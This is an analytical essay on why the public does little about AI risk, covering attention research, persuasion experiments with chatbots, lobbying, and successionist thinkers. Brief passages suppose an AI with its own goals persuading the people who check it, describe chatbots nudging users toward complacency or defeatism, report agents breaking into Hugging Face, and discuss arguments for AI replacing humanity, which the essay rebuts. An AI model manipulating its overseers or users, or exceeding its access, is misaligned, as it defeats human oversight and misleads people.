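Anthony Downs described how distraction works over time in his 1972 article *Up and Down with Ecology*. In his issue-attention cycle, experts know about a problem before the public notices it. A dramatic event then makes the public alarmed but confident that society can solve the problem. People gradually realise how much money and sacrifice a solution would take, and some of them get discouraged, bored or frightened. Finally, public attention shifts to another problem and returns to the first only occasionally, although laws and agencies created during the alarm may survive.

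Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the issue-attention cycle if it harmed only a minority, if it arose from arrangements that benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it was not exciting enough to hold attention. The first condition fits job losses from AI better than it fits extinction. The second fits AI very well. The third has not fit so far, because AI has been exciting.

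A stronger claim is that people have a finite pool of worry, so more worry about one danger leaves less for others. The COVID-19 pandemic provided a natural test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen. Participants considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19. This is the best single study of the question because it followed the same people before and during the pandemic, but it covers only one country and one competing danger, so it can't settle the question.

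Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used surveys and social media posts to study worry and attention separately. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but greater worry about one was not associated with less worry about the other. So attention seems to be limited in a way that worry isn't. The distinction applies to AI because a person can be sincerely worried about it whenever a pollster asks and still not think about it for the rest of the month.

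The same question arises within the AI debate, where critics say talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people saw headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits. Participants worried more about present harms than about extinction, and the catastrophic headlines did not reduce that worry. The experiments measured concern just after people saw a few headlines, so they can't show whether campaigns about extinction take up time that politicians or journalists would otherwise give to other harms.

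### Getting used to gradual change

People judge what is normal by recent experience, so they can miss a large change that arrives in small steps. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome in 1995. He argued that each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as natural, even though fishing had already depleted them.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly people get used to unusual weather. Using more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States, they compared how much people wrote about the weather with how unusual the temperature was for that place and time of year. Unusual temperatures prompted more posts at first but fewer once they had recurred for several years. The baseline that best explained the posts was the weather of the previous two to eight years, so people judging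 by that baseline would barely notice a change spread over several decades.

However, extreme heat and cold still made the language of people's posts more negative, even after they had stopped remarking on the weather. Something similar may be happening with AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* finds that Americans' views of AI science did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although more people were using AI. If so, silence about the latest AI system is poor evidence that people have accepted it.

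AI also improves much faster than the climate warms, which could make each change easier to notice. But Trippenbach and colleagues point to exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate growth that builds on itself. People with this bias expect next year's progress to resemble last year's, so they may adjust to each new system and still underestimate the next.

### Helplessness and inevitability

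In Coleman and colleagues' first survey, 92 per cent of Americans said humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. Americans were much less confident that ordinary citizens could help. When another American sample rated who could meaningfully reduce the risk on a seven-point scale, governments scored 5.8, companies 4.9, social movements 4.0 and typical citizens 3.0.

This lack of efficacy, the belief that one's actions will have an effect, probably discourages people from joining campaigns. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) combined earlier studies of collective action and found that taking part correlated with believing the group could succeed (0.34) about as strongly as with a sense of injustice (0.35) and identification with the group (0.38). Many of the studies were surveys, so people may also have gained confidence by taking part. If efficacy matters, a campaign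 that asks citizens to press their government has an advantage over one that asks them to stop using chatbots, because people already think governments can do the most.

The belief that AI progress is inevitable could change what people think of AI as well as discourage them. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told some participants that a lower speed limit was certain to become law and others that it was only likely to. Compared with people who read nothing about its chances, those who thought the new limit was certain liked it more, and those who thought it was only likely liked it less. People apparently accept a restriction when they can't escape it but resent it when they might still avoid it.

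By this logic, a public that considers advanced AI certain to arrive may find reasons to welcome it, while a public that sees a real chance of stopping it may become more hostile. Defeatism would then help create support for AI as well as weaken opposition to it. But a speed limit is a minor nuisance, and psychologists have tested this effect mostly on policies and election results. Nobody has shown that it extends to something people expect to kill them.

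### Misjudging what others think

People who would join a large effort may do nothing because they think few others would join. For *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024), Andre, Boneva and colleagues interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted more political action. According to Our World in Data, respondents guessed on average that only 43 per cent of people in their own country would be willing to give, and they guessed too low in every country.

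In a separate 2025 survey of 140 countries, the United States had one of the largest gaps between people's own climate views and those they attributed to others, according to Gallup. Nine of the ten countries with the largest gaps were rich.

Saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to paying, and some of the 69 per cent would surely refuse if asked for the money. Participants who guessed 43 per cent may have been estimating how many people would actually pay. If so, they underestimated how many would say yes but were roughly right about how many would pay.

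In other cases, correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think has changed what they do. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately reject a view that they think most others hold. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) summarises research showing that it can last for years and then collapse quickly once people learn what others think. In Saudi Arabia, for example, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most young married men supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. After learning the true figure, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of those who were not told.

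People may make the opposite mistake about AI. Psychologists who ran a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments reported in June 2026 that participants consistently underestimated how positively others felt about AI, which made them less willing to use it themselves. If the same is true of whole populations, people who want to restrict AI may overestimate how many others agree with them, and showing them the real figures could weaken their movement. But the study measured attitudes to adopting AI, and a person can like using AI and still want strict rules for it, so the study doesn't show whether people misjudge how many others would support a halt.

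### When doing little is reasonable

Many people who are concerned about AI but don't act are being reasonable, though these explanations can make them sound irrational. One person's effort changes the odds very little, so anyone who thinks ordinary citizens are nearly powerless is close to right. A parent who spends the evening on her child's asthma instead of on AI policy may be using her time well.

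Ranking extinction below healthcare is also defensible. Most people die of disease, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today could put healthcare first even while believing the chance of extinction was 5 per cent. Coleman and colleagues' participants ranked extinction above car crashes, which is consistent with this reasoning because an American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is roughly 1 per cent. The participants' ranking looks wrong mainly to people who give great weight to future generations.

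Experts give the public no agreed answer to act on. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 41 per cent of AI experts less familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems too capable for people to check directly) agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 15 per cent of those who knew the concept. Learning about safety research may correct a mistaken belief, or people who already worry may be more likely to study it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which consulted 272 experts, similarly cautions that people who volunteer for such studies may be more worried than their colleagues.

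These reasons are a better defence of one person doing little than of society doing little. In Coleman and colleagues' survey, the median American estimated that the world spends 2 per cent of its income on reducing extinction risks and said it should spend 11 per cent. By respondents' own standards, society does far too little, even if each of them has good reason to leave the work to others. One person's lack of influence also doesn't explain why people rank AI low in a poll, since naming it takes no effort. Apathy, distraction and an honest judgment that other problems matter more are all better explanations for the low ranking.

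### What a sudden disaster would change

An AI disaster visible to everyone would remove the problem of gradual change, because people would not need to remember how things stood ten years earlier. It would also end distraction for a time. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* notes that people tend to fear sudden mass deaths, as in a plane crash, more than heart disease, which kills far more people, but one at a time.

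A disaster might not have to kill many people to alarm the public. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) argues that psychological, social and cultural processes can cause great public concern about events that experts consider minor. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, for instance, killed nobody at the time but badly damaged public trust in nuclear power. People can react more to what they think an accident reveals about future ones than to the number of victims.

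Shared alarm would probably also reduce the perception gap, because people could see how frightened others were. But they might misread what others wanted, since people who fear AI can have quite different demands.

A disaster would do little to make one person's effort more effective or AI less useful in daily life. Experts could still disagree, this time over whether a criminal, a careless company or the AI system itself was the cause. Whether people came to see AI as more or less inevitable would depend on what happened next. If the authorities quickly shut the system down, people would have evidence that humans could control AI, whereas a failed attempt might persuade them that resistance was pointless.

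Public attention to the disaster would also fade. In Downs's cycle, interest starts to fall when people learn what they would have to give up for a solution, and for AI that would include tools many of them use every day. Limits on AI would therefore have the best chance of passing soon after the disaster, when people would know least about its cause.

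## Persuasion by opposing sides, in experiments and in campaigns

Campaigners on both sides of the AI debate try to change public opinion without waiting for a disaster. Their success depends on whether their arguments change people's minds and whether those people then act.

### Do warnings work?

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes and spent 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Before the event, the median attendee thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Afterwards the median was 70 per cent.

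The change was smaller than those two figures suggest. Attendees chose between ranges such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, so the median could only move in large steps. The average rose by 6 points, and 61 per cent of the 89 people who completed both surveys gave the same answer twice. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and the rest kept them the same.

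The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. About half of the 180 people present didn't complete both surveys. Some who did may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who is one of the paper's two authors.

Randomised experiments are better evidence, and they also find modest effects. In two of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading five headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In one experiment, readers also rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which hints that such headlines distract from those harms. But that result narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and a larger experiment did not reproduce it.

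### Changing opinions without prompting action

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested messages from both sides. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, showing some of them a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation and giving a control group nothing to read. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs in an optimistic version, predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions in a pessimistic one, and combined the two messages in a balanced one.

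Initially, 64 per cent of people wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points. People reacted more to the statement that opposed their earlier view of the technology, so the messages brought the hopeful and gloomy groups closer together.

None of the statements made people more willing to sign a petition, and the optimistic and balanced ones reduced willingness by about 3 points. Across the whole sample, 43 per cent said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3 per cent followed the link and did so. Half of those signatures went to the balanced petition, which asked for policies that both promote AI and protect workers. The study has not been peer reviewed, and because it is about jobs, a warning about extinction might affect action differently. It does suggest a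 reason for politicians to avoid the subject, since raising it may change voters' opinions without gaining active supporters.

Which danger a campaign stresses also matters. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. They also note that web searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. This supports the strategy they recommend as campaigners, building pressure for regulation through harms that people can picture in their own families.

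A real incident may make the larger danger from AI easier to picture. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reaction to each part of a script. In July the script cited warnings from the technology executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the script told how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Warnings about future dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

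The script also changed in other ways between the two rounds, such as acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. Focus groups are also small, and Engagious does not name its client. Still, participants in the first round supported six specific safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners may be able to win support for rules that would reduce the danger even if they don't convince people that AI could end humanity.

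### AI systems as persuaders

Campaigners can now have AI models argue for them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

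In these experiments, using personal information about each person added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect, though many people fear that AI will persuade this way. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked much better, making it 27 per cent more persuasive than when it was simply told to persuade. Extra training for persuasion also helped, and it made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as a much larger one. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

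*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. They competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. Each person they talked to rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The table gives the average shift in ratings compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

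| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. They could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results did not improve significantly, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

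The AI's lead came mostly from speed and volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People were also poor at noticing errors, since their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the number of false claims it made.

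AI also increased donations more than human canvassers did. In a separate experiment, people talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence. Giving away part of a small bonus is easier than joining a march, but it takes more commitment than answering the opinion questions used in most persuasion research.

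### If an AI argued its own case

The owner of a widely used AI system could have it argue against restrictions on AI, and the system would probably do so. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots agreed to carry out the political persuasion task in every conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could gain power even if everyone had equal access to their models, because the companies decide which positions the models will argue for. An AI system with goals of its own could use the same skills to persuade the people responsible for checking it.

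Either could succeed by making people complacent or defeatist, in Park and Tegmark's terms, without making them welcome rule by AI. A chatbot could reassure one user that the danger is exaggerated and tell another that it's too late to stop AI, and the two might never learn that they were told different things. The small benefit from personal information doesn't rule this out, because the model in those experiments tailored its arguments for a single conclusion rather than choosing the conclusion that would best keep each person from acting.

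AI is a topic well suited to this kind of persuasion, because there are many claims on both sides and ordinary users can check few of them. But the AI persuaders in these experiments argued for positions on British politics in which they had no stake. People who know that a chatbot's maker would lose money from a ban may discount what the chatbot says about it. Supporters of restrictions can use AI too, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer opponents.

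### Chatbots that reduce hostility

The same technology could help a divided public cooperate. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked American Democrats and Republicans to talk to chatbots that played a typical member of the other party. In one of their five studies, Democrats who spent ten minutes with a Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. In another, participants chose between talking to a real member of the other party and spending three minutes thinking about their own death. Among those who had first talked to a chatbot from the other side, 67 per cent chose the conversation, compared with 61 per cent of those who had not.

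The chatbots seem to have helped by correcting mistaken beliefs. Democrats had greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying environmentally friendly products. The Republican chatbot also understated this, but by less, so talking to it brought Democrats closer to the truth. A chatbot that misrepresented Republicans more badly could have made the misunderstanding worse.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Americans talk with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. When the chatbot posed as a member of the other party and agreed with them, people became warmer towards that party. When it posed as a member of their own party and disagreed, the gap between their warmth towards the two parties also narrowed, but mainly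 because they became cooler towards their own. Someone who wanted to weaken a movement against AI could exploit this cooling effect with chatbots that pose as disaffected members.

Warmer feelings may not lead to cooperation either. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, 658 white Americans talked to a chatbot about Latin American immigrants. Conversations that stressed a shared American identity made participants less inclined to see immigrants as a separate group, but had no significant direct effect on whether participants helped them. A chatbot that promoted a common human identity might also fail to increase cooperation.

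### Election spending

In the United States, companies and wealthy individuals can spend unlimited amounts on elections through super PACs, political committees that cannot legally coordinate with candidates. Trippenbach and colleagues compare the new committees that oppose AI regulation with those of the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 the crypto committee Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. Its advertisements attacked her honesty and did not mention cryptocurrency.

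AI committees have used the same approach. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single set of national rules instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety law in the New York legislature. Advertisements attacked him over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities.

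On the other side, two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's political organisation in February 2026. So the contest is partly between AI companies, and voters who distrust the whole industry may struggle to tell which candidates are independent of it.

The result of a race fought over immigration is poor evidence of what voters think about AI. The spending can still influence policy, because other legislators can see that sponsoring an AI safety law may attract a well-funded opponent. Few voters rank AI high enough to reward them for taking that risk.

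Foreign governments might also want to influence the debate. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. A government that wanted a rival country to fall behind in AI could encourage opponents of AI there, or it could support both sides if it mainly wanted to create discord.

### Doubt, blame and division

Companies have often protected a harmful product by raising doubts about the evidence against it, which gives people a respectable reason to wait even if they aren't persuaded that the product is safe. In 1954 American tobacco companies announced in hundreds of newspapers that they would fund research into smoking and health, and for decades afterwards they insisted that the question was still open. An executive at one company wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Exxon's scientists forecast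 global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Tobacco companies hid what they knew, whereas several heads of AI companies have publicly warned that their products could be catastrophic. Scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, but nobody has comparable evidence about extinction from AI. Independent experts sincerely disagree about the risk, so an AI company that wanted to spread doubt could quote them, and a person who expresses doubt isn't necessarily working for the industry.

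A second method is to shift the blame. Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter charity, ran a famous advertisement with the slogan "People start pollution. People can stop it." According to Park and Tegmark, the packaging industry and companies such as Coca-Cola created the charity, and its campaign shifted responsibility from the firms that made disposable packaging to the people who dropped it. A group backed by Exxon, Dow and other companies later promoted plastic recycling, which drew attention away from how much plastic they produced.

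Blaming individuals can also divide a movement. Park and Tegmark argue that Keep America Beautiful separated environmentalists who wanted to clean up litter from those who thought cleaning up distracted from the need for less packaging. They do not measure this division, and many people presumably both picked up litter and supported packaging laws. An AI company could similarly shift blame by presenting every harm as misuse by a criminal or a careless customer. Many Americans might accept this, because more of them worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own.

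Park and Tegmark think remarks by technology leaders use the same methods. They quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who said that companies would have to deal with familiar kinds of misuse whether or not an existential crisis came later. In their view, this encourages people to see present and future harms as competing concerns. But the remark is true, and independent critics of the industry make the same distinction. Park and Tegmark also acknowledge that such statements don't prove an intent to divide people. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that the public is hard to split in this way. The split may matter more among the researchers and activists who would have to lead a movement.

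### Are the warnings themselves promotion?

Some critics make a similar accusation against people who warn about extinction. Warning that a product could end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which might attract investors. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats an argument by one of its authors that wealthy groups in rich countries who talk of existential risk increase investment in the digital economy, at the expense of people in poorer countries. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that dismissed such warnings as "fearmongering narratives" and called for serious discussion of actual risks.

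Critics also suspect that the warnings are meant to win favourable rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. A large company can afford the lawyers and tests that a licence requires, but a small rival or a group that gives its models away may not. Others object to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on extinction risk. A critic in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* predicts a backlash against letting the movement set the agenda for regulation.

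These suspicions are reasonable when the person giving the warning sells AI. They fit less well with academics who have no AI company to promote, or with campaigners who want the companies to stop. Warning of extinction is also a risky way to advertise, since it gives governments a reason to ban the product. Some industry leaders are spending heavily to defeat people who write AI rules, so the industry as a whole doesn't seem to expect the warnings to bring it favourable ones. Companies may disagree about which rules they want. A warning can serve the speaker's interests and still be sincere and correct, so exposing a motive doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

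The charge can still affect how people respond. A movement needs people to believe those who describe the danger, and about a quarter of Americans in Politico's poll thought AI leaders' warnings were marketing. If an AI company's chief executive gave a well-founded warning of an immediate danger, these people might ignore it.

### What limits persuasion

Arguments about AI may be much less persuasive when people also hear the other side. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans by the research group AI Impacts. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment before and after reading an argument. In the first poll, they lowered their estimates much more often than they raised them, even though the arguments were meant to show that AI was dangerous. One comment on the results blamed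 the counterarguments that accompanied some of the arguments, saying they had reversed the effect. The polls were too informal to establish this.

Opponents of the warnings can draw on objections that people already hold. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined objections to a 2023 statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of those who explained their disagreement, 23 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, about 9 per cent said that humans would stay in control of it, and many argued that other threats were more urgent. The case for AI is also open to challenge. Participants in Engagious' focus groups didn't believe many of the claims in a script that promised huge gains in health, food production and the economy.

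Distrust of the source also limits persuasion. Of the ten arguments that AI Impacts tested, the appeal to expert opinion was the least effective, although campaigners use it constantly. The most effective arguments described ordinary human processes getting out of control. Together with the conservatives' reaction to Musk, Altman and Amodei, these results suggest that many people would rather judge a danger for themselves than rely on somebody's authority.

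People may not distrust AI enough to resist being persuaded by it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. An explicit warning seems to work better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), reading a general warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their views gave participants some protection. Governments could require such warnings, but the warnings might also make people distrust a chatbot that was telling the truth.

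The most consistent limit is time. Researchers who contacted participants again found that much of the effect had gone.

| Study | What changed | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political views after talking to GPT-4o | – | 36–42% of the effect left after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political views after talking to an AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
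| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political views after talking to a human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5–10 months, not clearly above zero |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 0.46 standard deviations | 0.05 after one week, not clearly above zero |
| Kim and colleagues | Gap in warmth between parties, after an opponent agreed | 5.3 points smaller | No clear effect after at least four weeks |

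A single conversation therefore can't create a lasting movement for or against AI. Because the effects fade, whoever can repeat the message has an advantage, and AI companies are well placed to do that because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. A campaigner would have to find the same people again and persuade them to listen. But in these experiments, no chatbot argued for the same position week after week. Repeated conversations might add up to a large change in opinion, or people might get tired of the argument and switch to another chatbot.

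## People who might side with AI out of conviction, interest or hostility

Some people would side with AI without any persuasion. A few already believe that it should inherit the world. Others might help an AI system that paid or frightened them, and some might help one because they want society destroyed.

### From *Mind Children* to the Worthy Successor

Successionism is older than today's AI. In *Mind Children* (1988), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would outgrow humans as children outgrow their parents. Humans would benefit from the machines' work for a while and then fade away. Moravec thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about humanity and might preserve individual minds. He welcomed this future, but he expected humanity's end to be peaceful rather than violent.

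Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains, forecast in *The Artilect War* (2005) that the dominant political question of this century would be whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects. Cosmists would see building them as humanity's highest purpose, while Terrans would want to prevent it because artilects might exterminate people. Cyborgists would try to become artilects by adding machinery to their own brains. De Garis reasoned that the Terrans would have to attack before the machines grew too powerful to stop, and he expected the resulting war to kill billions of people.

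In this forecast, humans go to war with one another before any AI has attacked them, so there must be enough Cosmists to fight. De Garis reported that when he asked his lecture audiences to choose a side, they usually split fairly evenly. But people who go to a talk about godlike machines are unusual, and raising a hand commits them to nothing. Since few Americans in the Rutgers poll would let AI make final decisions unsupervised, Cosmists would probably be badly outnumbered.

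Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, is the most distinguished successionist today. A 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, summarised in Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, called people like him "cheerful apocalyptics". Sutton compared AI systems to children and asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who misbehaved. He said that if humans really were holding the universe back, it would be OK for them to go. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he began his reply with "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

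The evidence about Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is second-hand. Max Tegmark recalls in his book *Life 3.0* that, at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. According to a news report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Page also accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk and Tegmark both disagree with Page about the danger of AI, and Page was arguing at a party rather than making a considered statement.

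Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done the most to turn the idea into a movement. He organises meetings about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether humans were the best carrier. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy.

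Some attendees did not want humanity to end. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him that most of the room disagreed. Afterwards, a biologist said he hoped humans would merge with AI, but he expected only a select group to do so. A researcher at a major AI company said he could accept human extinction because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Vox concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view. A private meeting with self-selected attendees can show that the view has reached the leading AI companies, but not how many of their employees share it.

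In 2015 the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church, Way of the Future, to promote the worship of a godhead based on AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) acknowledges that some such religions and ideologies may not have lasted long, but says one that asks people to let AI set humanity's goals could soon gain support.

### Is it a prejudice to favour humans?

The best argument for succession starts from an idea that many people accept about animals. Pain is bad whoever feels it, so species alone can't determine how much a creature's interests count. Philosophers call the opposite view speciesism, by analogy with racism. If an AI system could think and feel, running on silicon would be no reason to give its interests less weight. And if such minds could have richer experiences than humans, live far longer and spread across the galaxy, a future that belonged to them might be much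 better than a human one.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that AIs are literally humanity's descendants, because they inherit human culture and evolution does not work only through DNA. He observes that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. In his view, the descendants most worth indulging inherit many features, need support, are likely to spread and do the least harm to other descendants. An AI that killed people's children would do poorly on the last criterion. One reader objects in a comment that people love particular humans and humanity in general, and don't value descendants merely for being descendants.

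Rejecting speciesism doesn't justify replacing anyone. If species is irrelevant, the interests of each of the eight billion living humans count as much as those of any AI. A successionist who would accept their deaths also has to assume that creating one happy being can make up for killing another. Almost everyone rejects this assumption among humans. For example, parents may not kill a child to have two happier ones. A successionist can avoid the objection by imagining that people gradually choose to have no children, but that is very different from a takeover.

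Another problem for successionists is that the AI replacing humanity might not be conscious. Astral Codex Ten contrasts two futures. In one, robots with hopes, art and political squabbles settle the galaxy and remember humans fondly. In the other, a machine with no inner life kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Consciousness might accompany only a few kinds of information processing, and the most powerful machines might not use any of them. Even conscious AIs might lack art or curiosity if these came from peculiarities of the human brain. Successionists who care about conscious experience should therefore want very good evidence that an AI is conscious before letting it take over, and nobody yet knows how to provide that evidence.

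The objection that people haven't consented to being replaced applies even if the successor is conscious and wise. An Astral Codex Ten essay describes a hypothetical fleet of advanced, conscious aliens coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources, and suggests that even Page would probably side with the humans. Being more advanced doesn't give the aliens a right to kill, just as it gave English colonists no right to wipe out Native Americans. Nearly everyone alive would refuse to let AI replace them by force, and no group of engineers has the authority to agree on their behalf.

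Sutton's comparison of AI with children has the same weakness, because good parents let their children surpass them but have no duty to let their children kill them.

These replies are strong against a violent takeover but weaker against a slow, voluntary change in the distant future. Many successionists may accept them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that some successionists, including Faggella, explicitly oppose the torment and destruction of humans. Sutton's acceptance was also conditional on humans being an obstacle to a better universe. If an AI attacked, successionists would have to decide whether it was the successor they had hoped for, and they would probably disagree with one another.

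### Accelerationists and the resigned

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, and people often confuse them with successionists. The two groups overlap in effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that emerged in 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But many accelerationists want rapid progress because they expect it to make humans healthier and richer.

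Vox blurs this distinction. It says that "tech heavyweights have come on board", citing the investor Marc Andreessen, who listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and put "e/acc" in his social media biography. This doesn't show that either man wants AI to replace humanity. Andreessen has argued that AI will improve human lives. An accelerationist who supports AI for that reason would oppose it for the same reason if he came to believe it was about to kill people.

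Others hope that humans will merge with AI. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, published in The Nation, describes a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman wrote that humanity could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". He may have changed his mind, or he may be saying what he thinks the public wants to hear.

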